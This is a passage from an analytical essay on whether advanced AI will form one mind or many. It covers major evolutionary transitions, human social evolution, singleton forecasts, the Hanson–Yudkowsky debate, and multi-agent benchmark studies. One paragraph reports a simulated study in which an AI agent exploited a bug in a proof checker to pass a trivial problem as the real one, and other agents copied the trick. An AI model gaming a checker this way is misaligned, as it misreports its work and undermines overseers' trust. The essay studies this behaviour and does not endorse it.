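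Groups can also suppress conflict by force. Because of the unusual way ants, bees and wasps inherit their genes, a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes the resulting conflict over who produces the males. Honeybee workers police one another by destroying eggs, and they do it so efficiently that a worker gains almost nothing by laying any. However, West and colleagues think policing played a limited part in most transitions within a species. Once a group has suppressed most cheating, further policing brings it little benefit, so selection tends not to produce complete control.

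Some conflict survives even in very unified groups. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, queen and workers forage as one unit but benefit from different ratios of males to females. Some biologists therefore count a colony as one organism only for traits that involve no conflict. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* uses a model to suggest that conflict over one trait can also make other traits less well adapted, which would leave less of the colony's behaviour unified.

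### Many parts with one set of interests

Evans and colleagues are right that these transitions produced new abilities by combining units, but the units often became simpler. McShea (2023) notes in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* that mitochondria lost many of their genes and that cells in highly integrated organisms have fewer internal parts than free-living single cells. An animal can do far more than any of its cells, and its abilities do not come from one especially capable cell. This is good evidence that a very capable system can have many parts.

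The history of such mergers is poor evidence that a superintelligence would have many sets of goals. The parts that combined most completely were those whose interests already matched, or came to match as they lost other ways to reproduce. If advanced AI followed the same path, the most likely result would be a large group agent whose many members act for the same ends. Evans and colleagues want conflict and oversight among agents with different roles, but a complete merger removes most of the conflict.

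However, individuals can share interests without a central ruler. A honeybee queen lays eggs but does not direct the workers, who coordinate through signals such as the waggle dance. No transition has left a single individual in charge of the world, either. Many animals and colonies still compete, and selection can shape a colony only because it has rivals. Biology therefore gives examples of many agents with one set of goals, but the world remains multipolar.

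The nearest AI equivalent to a clonal group is a fleet of copies of one model. But an animal's body cells work together because their genes are passed on through its eggs or sperm. A copied model gains nothing similar from the success of the other copies. Its goals come from training and instructions, so copies with the same code may not act as one.

### Are human societies becoming organisms?

West and colleagues list humans among the species that have not made a major transition, because people meet neither condition. Others think a transition may be under way. Carmel's *Human societal development* (2023) compares the past 12,000 years of human history with the evolution of animals and insect colonies on three measures: the size of the largest polity (a self-governing society, from a tribe to an empire), the number of occupations, and whether a small group could leave and survive on its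 own.

| Society | Approximate population | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribes | Hundreds | 2–4 |
| Uruk and its hinterland, over 5,000 years ago | 90,000 | More than 10 |
| Egypt, 4,500 to 3,900 years ago | 1.6 million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Modern states | Over 1 billion in China since 1982 | 5,412 on one American list |

Carmel argues that it became almost impossible for a group to leave and start a new society once Mesopotamian cities had potters, weavers, soldiers and clerks who each knew only part of what a society needs. A few hunter-gatherers could start a new band because most adults had most of the skills. Farmers could still do something similar for a long time, as Polynesians did when they settled Easter Island around 800 years ago, but Greek colonies kept up their ties with other Greek cities. Carmel acknowledges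 that there are no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past, so he infers the rate mostly from specialisation.

Carmel's size measure also makes history look smoother than it was. He recorded a polity only when it set a new size record, so his series cannot go down, even though empires collapsed between these dates. Carmel compares these empires to primitive organisms that do not live long, and interprets the collapses as a sign that the transition is at an early stage. They could equally be a sign that no transition is taking place.

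The biggest difference is in reproduction. In early multicellular organisms and insect colonies, the first division of labour was between members that reproduced and members that did not. Human societies have thousands of occupations, but no society has left reproduction to a separate class. Carmel replies that societies can change through learning and do not need differences in reproduction. On that account, a human transition is possible, but only without the feature that did most to align interests in the biological cases.

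Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a theory they published in *BioScience* in 2025, offer a possible cause. They argue that people increasingly inherit useful traits through culture rather than genes, and that culture tends to strengthen groups. To compare the two, they use a standard equation for how fast a trait changes:

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S*/*G*.

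Here *h*² is the share of the trait's variation that is inherited, *S* is the strength of selection and *G* is the time between generations. For genes, *G* is the time between a parent's birth and a child's, and for culture it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be seconds. If *h*² and *S* were the same for both, a technique that people passed on after a year would change 20 times as fast as a gene with a 20-year generation.

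Medicine shows how culture can pre-empt genetic change. Caesarean sections save women who might otherwise have died in childbirth, which weakens selection against the genes that made birth dangerous. More of their daughters then need the operation, and so depend on a society that can provide it. Groups can also succeed at their members' expense. The first farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them, but organised farming states still spread over most of the world.

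Waring and Wood propose two measures of progress. One is the share of differences between people that culture explains, out of the share that culture and genes explain together. The other is the proportion of variation in fitness that comes from differences between groups:

*T*ω = σ²(group) / σ²(total).

Both indices would approach 1 in a completed transition. Waring and Wood think humans have recently entered the last of three stages but are still far from the end. They base this on a review of examples, not on measured values of the indices, and they acknowledge that genes have an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

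In Starr (2026), *Human Evolution May Be Undergoing a Major Shift*, Waring asks whether a person's genes or country matters more to how their life turns out. For many people, country probably matters more. But *T*ω measures dependence on a group, and people can depend on a group without sharing its interests. For example, a tenant farmer may depend on an estate to survive and still want a larger share of the harvest.

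### People still leave and rebel

McShea sees people's membership in many groups at once as a reason to doubt that societies are units at all. A cell belongs to one tissue in one animal, whereas a person has a family, an employer, a religion and a nation, whose memberships often overlap only partly. People also change jobs, emigrate and overthrow governments. A liver cell cannot become a nerve cell, and the closest cellular equivalent to a revolt is cancer. Waring and Wood report that Szathmáry himself considers human groups too short-lived for a major transition in the purely biological sense. They respond that a culture can persist while its members come and go.

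McShea also asks whether people have lost parts as cells did, and finds little evidence of any comparable loss. Even if human brains shrank because societies began to think together, a smaller brain has not necessarily lost any parts.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers the decisive objection to be that societies rarely reproduce. Natural selection builds complex organisms when many individuals reproduce, their offspring differ, and the better-adapted ones leave more descendants. Societies seldom produce daughter societies. They mostly grow, absorb their neighbours or last, and selection among a few slow-growing societies is unlikely to produce anything as integrated as an animal.

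Some researchers avoid this problem by treating bundles of traditions, such as everything involved in hunting large game, as the new individuals. Nejad Kourki answers that a tradition is more like a trait than an organism. He accepts that societies may have an interest in growth, and that models of how people's interests become aligned could help explain large societies. I think this is the right way to preserve the comparison. Companies and states can act as units without reproducing like animals, but then contracts, laws and force explain their unity, and the history of cells is little help in predicting how far the merging will go.

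The same objection weakens Evans and colleagues' use of biology. They put writing, law and bureaucracy in the same series as the major transitions, but if human institutions did not produce a new kind of individual, the series consists of two different processes. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which Szathmáry co-wrote, calls the whole field "still largely speculative". It also describes another proposal, which concerns AI. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that people and AI could one day form a joint organism, but only if children inherit the interactions that affect their parents' fitness. Using the same chatbot as everyone else would not meet that condition.

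### The last human species

Human evolution also went from many species to one, in a much simpler way. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, their relatives the Denisovans further east, and small-bodied humans on islands in South-East Asia. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* is the only human species left.

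Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, so brain size alone cannot explain why *Homo sapiens* replaced them. One explanation is that *Homo sapiens* lived in larger or better-connected groups, which would have kept more skills and recovered faster after a bad year. This fits Henrich's model of skill loss in small populations. *Homo sapiens* had also reached the Middle East long before Neanderthals vanished, but did not replace them then. But Neanderthal braincases had a different shape, so their brains may have differed from ours in ways other than size. Archaeologists also disagree about whether Neanderthal technology was worse, and by how much.

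Other explanations don't depend on a difference in ability. Neanderthals were few and scattered, and a small population can die out through inbreeding or a run of bad luck. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from Siberia were about as closely related as half-siblings, though a later genome from Croatia shows no such recent inbreeding. Rapid swings in climate may have broken up their range, and newcomers may have brought diseases. Some Neanderthals were also absorbed into modern human populations, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. Several of these causes could have acted together, and the evidence does not establish any one of them as the main cause.

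If the explanation based on larger groups is right, it supports the claim that numbers and shared knowledge matter. It also shows how a collective advantage can reduce variety, because the better-connected population may displace the other. But the surviving *Homo sapiens* still lived in many separate groups that competed with one another, rather than becoming a single agent.

### From bands to a world government

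Bostrom bases his argument for a future singleton on political history. People lived first in bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international institutions. He extends this trend to a single authority at the top. He argues that people would have a motive to take this last step because some problems, such as arms races, may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and another catastrophe might persuade people to go further. Once a singleton existed, surveillance and other security technologies might let it last forever.

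*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes how polities have grown larger and fewer since the Stone Age, with many reversals. But it notes that the end of colonial empires increased the number of smaller states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. According to *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, the modern state system that began in Europe has been exceptionally resistant to conquest by any one empire. The Dutch, the British and then the Americans led it without absorbing their main rivals. But each leading power was larger relative to the whole system than the one before, which gives Bostrom some support.

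Population figures give Carmel's argument less support. His figures for the largest polity rise steeply, but so did the number of people on Earth. The Persian Empire had 17–35 million people about 2,500 years ago, when the world probably had between 100 and 200 million. China had roughly a fifth of the world's people in 1500 and again in 1982, and India, now the most populous country, has slightly less than a fifth. By this rough measure, the largest state's share of the world's population has not grown for at least five centuries. A singleton could still arise if one power came to dominate the rest without governing them directly, but the growth of states does not show that this is likely.

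Even a completed trend would produce a different kind of unity from the one in an animal.

| Process | Example | What happens to the parts | Sets of interests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Cells in an animal | They survive but cannot reproduce alone | Close to one |
| Displacement | Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | One population disappears, leaving some of its genes | Those of all the survivors |
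| Political union | The unification of Egypt | People survive and keep their own families and aims | Many, under one government |

Political union centralizes control without making people want the same things, so it can break up. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and many empires split into separate states for the peoples they had conquered. Bostrom's idea of a permanent singleton therefore depends on technology that could prevent such splits, which no past empire had.

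## Do the reasons humans needed many minds apply to AI?

The third premise of the evolutionary argument, that groups help any intelligence, not just humans, depends on how many human limits AI shares. Humans have small skulls and short lives, talk slowly, and cannot copy skills from one head to another.

### Human limits and AI limits

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve, including faster input and output, larger working memory and exact copying. These advantages remove or loosen most of the limits that human groups had to work around.

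| Limit on one person | How groups get round it | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Many brains work on one problem | No fixed limit, but larger models cost more |
| Death | The old teach the young | Not in principle, but today's agents forget most of what they learn at work |
| Slow speech | Specialists handle the details and pass on summaries | Much less |
| Skills that nobody can copy directly | Teaching and practice | Not between copies of one model, but partly between different models |
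| Limited working time | Division of labour | Much less, except where work has to wait for events |

Food and childbirth limit the size of human brains, but developers can enlarge a model as long as they can pay for the chips, electricity and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows about tenfold a year. Their estimate combines yearly gains of 1.5 times in computing per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. More compute does not improve ability proportionally, and moving data between thousands of chips can take longer than the calculations themselves. Still, individual AI systems are improving quickly, whereas human brains had stopped growing by the time farming and science arrived.

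Death is a weaker limit for AI because owners can back up a system, pause it and restart it with its memory intact. But when training ends, developers usually freeze a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. An agent that spends a day learning to use a company's software holds that knowledge only in its context, the text it is working from. The agent loses it when the task ends unless someone saves it. Agents can leave notes for later agents, much as people left instructions for their successors, so the need to pass on knowledge still applies to present systems.

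Language models can read several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, so AI organisations might need fewer layers of management. Faster communication makes large groups work better, but it also makes a group harder to distinguish from a single system. Copies of one model can average the changes that learning makes to their parameters, and all apply that average. The copies then stay identical and are in effect one model that learns in many places at once.

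Slow speech may also have helped people. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people can communicate so little of what they think that they have to form abstractions and detailed ideas of what others know. Machines that can send each other everything may never need to do this. Training on human text gives models many human abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

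Training a surgeon takes years and produces one surgeon, while a developer can copy a trained model as easily as any other file. But AI systems can copy learned skills directly only if they share the same design. A model from one company can't simply load what a rival's model has learned, so the two have to exchange text and examples, as people do. Even full recordings of another agent's decisions may not be enough, since they don't always show why the decisions worked. Models from rival companies would therefore have more of the difficulty humans have in sharing skills than copies under one owner would.

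No person has time to master every trade. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to hunt or farm for his food. A single AI model, by contrast, already knows something about most fields, and its owner can run it day and night. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial and comes from giving the same general model different prompts. In such cases, using many agents helps mostly because they work in parallel.

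### Limits that remain

Computing power is still scarce, so developers have to choose between one large system and many small ones. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, writes that the best known way to increase capability is to train one big model rather than divide the same computing power among millions of tiny ones. A trained model can then be copied without further training, so developers can have reason to train a few very large models and run many copies of them as agents.

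Limited context is another reason to use several agents, since each can hold a different part of a large job. But researchers are trying to give models much longer or even unlimited contexts, so this reason may not last.

Communication takes fewer resources for AI than for humans, but it still takes some. If each of 1,000 agents writes a 1,000-word report and reads everyone else's, each reads about a million words, and the group reads about a billion. Summaries reduce the load, as they do in human organisations, but they leave things out.

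Physical experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, because cells have to grow and chemicals have to react. If waiting for results takes up a tenth of a project's time, even an unlimited number of agents cannot finish it more than ten times faster. Running many experiments at once helps, but that requires many laboratories, which a single mind might be able to run.

Local information makes a better case for separate agents. Only the sensors in one factory may be able to detect a machine fault, and they may produce too much data to send elsewhere in time. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a system on Earth cannot steer a vehicle on Mars from moment to moment. Making quick decisions in many places requires something in each place that can decide. However, all these agents could have the same goals and owner.

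Genewein and colleagues also describe an "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that AI may be unable to form new concepts from raw observations because it learns mostly from concepts humans have already formed. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. AI systems now solve famous mathematics problems, but this does not settle whether the barrier exists, because humans had already stated those problems. If it does exist, single systems might stall near human level while groups went further through speed and numbers. It is less clear how a group could form new concepts if none of its members can.

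AI would follow the human path most closely if individual systems stopped improving while computing power kept growing. Owners could then run millions of systems of roughly human ability, and organising them would become the main way to make AI more capable. This forecast is reasonable if individual systems do stop improving, but we cannot tell from human history whether they will.

### Genetic, memetic and cooperative improvement

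Genewein and colleagues sort the ways AI could help improve AI into three kinds, each named after a process in human evolution. Genetic improvement changes a system's design, such as its code, training method or chips. Memetic improvement adds reusable products of thought, including proofs, software, notes and training data. Cooperative improvement comes from division of labour, when specialists save resources that the group then uses to grow and specialise further.

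In recent history, human abilities have improved mostly through culture and cooperation because genes change so slowly. AI developers can change designs quickly, so Genewein and colleagues think design changes, the AI counterpart of genetic changes, could play a much larger role in AI than genetic changes have played in humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. If so, using human history as a guide to AI would overstate the importance of improvements that depend on society.

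Memetic improvement also doesn't need a society when the learner never dies. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its basic design. A scientist can build on their own notes for a few decades, but an AI system could do so indefinitely. The evidence on cumulative culture therefore supports the forecast that advanced AI will accumulate knowledge, but a single system could do this.

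Only cooperative improvement requires a group by definition. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this kind of improvement will play a major or a minor role.

### Copies in the population model

Henrich's formula helps to show what exact copying would change. Applying it to AI is an original calculation, not one of Henrich's, and it is only an illustration because he devised the formula for people. The change in average skill per generation is

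Δz = −α + β(ε + ln *N*),

with α as the copying loss, β as the spread in results and ε at about 0.577, as before. For AI agents, a generation is one round in which every agent copies the best performer and tries again.

Exact copying makes α zero. The smallest population that avoids decline is then e^(−0.577), or about 0.56, so even a single agent can preserve a skill. But if the copies also behave identically, β is zero too, and Δz is zero however many copies there are, so the skill neither declines nor improves.

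In people, imperfect copying causes both the losses and much of the useful variation, so a population cannot easily have one without the other. AI developers can separate them by storing the best version so far and experimenting with copies of it. They can give the copies different instructions or data, or add randomness to their answers. If an experiment fails, they still have the stored version.

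Suppose, then, that α is zero and β stays the same.

| Agents | Gain per round | Compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58β | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7.49β | 13 times |
| 10,000 | 9.79β | 17 times |
| 1,800,000 | 14.98β | 26 times |

Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 speeds up progress by about 31%. Doubling the progress of 1,000 agents would take either increasing their number to about 1.8 million or running each round twice as fast. By this calculation, a single agent running 13 times as fast could keep up with 1,000 at normal speed. The group still has an advantage if nobody can make a single agent that fast, or if the slow part of each round is an experiment.

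Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about adding agents. The 18-fold increase in researchers behind steady progress in computer chips took decades, but they point out that an owner could multiply AI researchers by the same factor within hours or weeks. In the formula, going from 1,000 agents to 18,000 speeds up progress by 39%, which could still be very valuable if the extra agents are cheap.

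The formula also assumes that agents can tell who did best. When they can't, fast, accurate copying spreads false successes as efficiently as real ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats.

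### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even if copies explore, they may explore in similar ways. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they will often succeed and fail on the same problems. A simple calculation, also original, shows how much this could matter. Let an agent's result be

*x* = *m* + *s*[√ρ *C* + √(1−ρ) *E*],

where *m* is the average result and *s* is the spread. *C* is a random part that all the agents share, and *E* is a random part that belongs to one agent. Both follow a normal distribution (an ordinary bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two agents' results is then ρ.

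The shared part raises or lowers every agent's result equally, so it cannot put one agent ahead of another. The best agent's expected lead over the group's average therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ). With 1,000 independent agents, the best is on average 3.24 *s* above the mean. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is √0.1 ≈ 0.316, and the lead falls to 1.02 *s*, about the same as the 1.03 *s* expected for the best of four independent agents.

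| Correlation between agents | Independent agents that would do as well as 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | About 56 |
| 0.9 | About 4 |
| 0.99 | Fewer than 2 |

More copies do little to solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.9, a million copies do about as well as ten independent agents.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a group even more when it averages its answers. Pilgrim and colleagues note that if errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the average error is the individual variance *s*² divided by the group size *N*. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the variance is instead *s*²[ρ + (1−ρ)/*N*]. At ρ = 0.9, averaging 1,000 answers reduces the error variance by only about 10%, compared with 99.9% for independent agents.

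These correlations are illustrative, not measured from real models. The true values will depend on the task and on how differently the agents approach it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical models can gain from working together, even with different prompts. Using models from several companies should reduce the correlations, but not eliminate them if the companies trained their models on much of the same text.

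An owner who wants more independent ideas has good reason to use different models, but those models can share the same goal. One company could train ten models in ten ways and give them all the same task. The advantage of diversity therefore favours a collective without making a multipolar outcome more likely.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what made humans different

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else, and they argued about the lessons of evolution as part of that debate. Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting all of these into one category nearly settles the argument in advance.

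Yudkowsky distinguished a process that makes improvements from the things it improves. A cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge dies with it, so only natural selection produces lasting improvements to cats. Humans also accumulate improvements by passing on skills through language and writing, but their brains have stayed much the same since the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would be improving the process that makes the improvements, so Yudkowsky thought earlier growth rates were a poor guide to its future. He also thought people gave culture too much credit and brains too little, since telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not turn them into scientists.

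In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, Hanson replied that this theory should fit the past. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to predict growth rates, because he was interested in how fast information improves, not in the number of people or the amount of grain. This makes his account harder both to refute and to test.

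The most relevant exchange is in Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), where two imaginary observers discuss early humans before civilisation. One argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans and should be almost as good at trading ideas. The other replies that humans will build on one another's ideas without chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee can't offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it.

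Hanson gave a different reason why humans left chimpanzees behind. Useful genes can hardly cross between species, so the changes that improved human brains could spread only as humans spread. Inventions leak between human groups through imitation and conversation, which limits how far the first inventor can get ahead. He asked what would stop AI innovations from leaking the same way. Yudkowsky answered that AI would improve mainly by rewriting its own mind, whereas a human can't install a better algorithm in their cortex.

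That answer explains why humans might fall behind, but not why other AIs would. An AI of similar design could install the improvement, and exact copying would let the improvement spread faster than any human invention. But its owner could keep it secret. The split between humans and chimpanzees is therefore a reasonable comparison for an AI whose rivals cannot copy it, while human history is a better one for AIs that can copy one another.

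Hanson and Yudkowsky were both writing about AI quite unlike today's. Hanson described Yudkowsky as forecasting "hand-coded" AI, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to begin as uploaded human brains. Developers instead trained large models on human writing, which gave AI access to human culture from the start.

### Has AI already had its cultural take-off?

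Pope argues that this head start makes human evolution a bad guide to AI. He was responding to the "sharp left turn", a forecast that AI will suddenly become capable in many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point to how quickly humans pulled ahead of other animals. Pope thinks that happened because culture let humans keep some of what they learned during their lives, while other animals learn a great deal and lose almost all of it when they die.

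He gives a rough calculation of how much learning had been wasted. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Nobody knows the true fraction, or how to compare a brain's update with a genetic one. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

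Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate because they already spend most of their computing power on training large models and keep the results. He is arguing against the sudden jump, not collective superintelligence, but his argument also weakens the third premise. If sharing knowledge helped humans so much because the knowledge would otherwise have been lost when people died, AI agents that start with that knowledge should gain less from sharing.

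Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI takes over more of AI research or seeks out its own training data. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) replies that these processes closely resemble human culture, in which humans worked out how to teach each other and produced better teaching material. He also argues that the human jump must count as some evidence for a jump in AI, because a history of slow, steady progress would have made one seem less likely.

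Pope answered that the human jump should not change our estimate of whether learning systems have a general tendency to jump. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and he thinks the human jump was almost certain either way because culture would have caused it. This is correct if culture fully explains the jump. But other animals also learn from one another, and human brains were changing too, so researchers can hardly be certain that culture alone explains it.

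Pope's picture of AI also has a gap. Mowshowitz reports researcher Steven Byrnes's point that language models, unlike humans and AlphaZero, could not keep learning by themselves. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the weaknesses of today's models. Agents now learn many things at work that no later agent receives, a small version of the waste Pope describes in animals. If developers found a reliable way to collect these lessons, AI could get a cultural boost after all, and more agents would bring back more lessons. But the developers could put all the lessons into one model.

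Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also considers human evolution a poor analogy for AI. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, he suggests imagining a designer called "Ev" who sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. In this version, the danger comes from letting a powerful learner run unsupervised for a long time, which could happen with one mind or with many.

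### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme objects more generally to using human society as a model. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a response to the *Science* essay by Evans and colleagues, he points out that groups also produce collective stupidity. He suggests that collective intelligence may have been stronger in the past and brought human knowledge to its present level, but that collective stupidity now cancels it out. AI agents that learned from humans might then get stuck at the same point.

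Holme's main example is the falling return on academic research, but the return may be falling only because the remaining problems are harder. Holme claims only that nobody knows which story is true, not that his pessimistic one is. He acknowledges that he too is arguing from human society, and he thinks everyone should stop doing so. Today's AI may resemble people because it learned from them, but commercial pressure could soon make it less like them.

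The comparison with humans is still useful because human groups show that losses in copying, shared mistakes, and the time and effort spent on communication can limit what a group achieves. Researchers can look for each of these in AI. But the size of these effects in people is only weak evidence of their size in systems that can copy themselves exactly and read a book in seconds. Researchers have to test groups of AI agents against single agents to find out whether collective intelligence outweighs collective stupidity in AI.

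## Do groups of AI agents outperform single ones?

A fair comparison gives one agent and a team of agents the same underlying model and the same total computing power. Otherwise the team can win just by doing more work. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, and a program can check its answers. Ten agents that never communicate will produce at least one correct answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), as long as their failures are independent. One agent making ten independent attempts would do just as well, but would take longer.

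Many reported gains don't pass this test. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, describes a lead agent that splits a research question into parts and hands them to subagents, which search at the same time. In Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the job and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Willison (2025), a software blogger who had doubted that such teams were worth the trouble, wrote that this description had changed his mind.

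The team also used many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Constellation Research, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. It concluded that teams succeed mostly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

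That is still a real advantage if a single agent can't make good use of a larger token budget, for example because its context fills up. But a better model can help more than a larger budget. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling the older model's token budget.

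### The same budget for one agent and for several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came much closer to a fair test. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same prompts, tools and overall budget, and compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
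- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

The results varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 81% better | 57% better |
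| Finding information online | 31.8% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 39% worse | 70% worse |

On average, across all tasks and kinds of team, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

Financial questions suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. Crafting did not divide as well. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first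 two agents only added messages.

The large differences in finance and crafting are convincing, but most of the others are not. Picking the best of four kinds of team after seeing the results overstates how well teams perform. On software and command-line tasks, each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The budgets weren't perfectly equal either. Kim, Gu and colleagues set the same limit on total steps and report that they matched reasoning tokens. Yet single agents took about seven turns per task while the teams averaged between 11 and 44, and centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. If the teams used more tokens, matching the budgets exactly would have made their results look worse.

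The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that extra agents do more harm than good once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. By then a team has less room to improve on the single agent, but its members still have to spend effort on communication. The rule fits the software and crafting results but not the office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time and debating teams did slightly better.

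The statistics behind the 45% figure are also weak. The figure comes from dividing the estimated effect of adding agents, 0.040, by how much that effect falls as single agents improve, 0.236. The true effect of adding agents could easily be zero. Kim, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the fall is only suggestive once they account for correlations between results on the same benchmark. They still call this saturation their most robust finding, because a single agent's score remained a significant predictor of performance. But that only means tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams.

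If the rule is roughly right, better individual models will keep reducing the value of teams on any given task. The study used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models would score higher on their own. Teams would then be most useful on new, harder tasks that single agents still fail.

Larger teams soon ran into trouble as well. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then got worse, while debating teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The number of turns, *T*, grew faster than the number of agents, *n*:

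*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, three agents need about 24 turns and ten need about 157, so each turn has to be much shorter if the budget is fixed. The figure for ten agents is extrapolated from small teams, and organising the agents differently could change it.

A newer study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found a similar limit in software development. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and total token use kept rising in larger teams. This result concerns token use rather than software quality, but it suggests that programmers' old complaint about oversized teams applies to AI as well.

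### Debate inside one model

A single agent has all its earlier work in one context, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. A team's different points of view should make up for this, but the internal debates cited in Evans and colleagues' *Science* essay suggest that one model can provide some of that variety by itself.

The evidence comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, who gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave the same problems to ordinary models, including two built from the same base models as the reasoning models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each written chain of reasoning and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour:

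- asking a question and then answering it
- shifting to a different perspective
- setting perspectives against each other
- reconciling them.

Gemini's ratings, which also covered social roles such as agreeing and disagreeing, matched a human rater's reasonably well, with an average agreement of 0.756, where 1 is perfect.

The reasoning models behaved far more like a group in conversation than their ordinary counterparts did, even after the researchers controlled for text length. The share of cases in which DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions was 34.5 percentage points higher than for its counterpart, and the share in which it shifted perspective was 21.3 points higher. For QwQ-32B the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. Most of these behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

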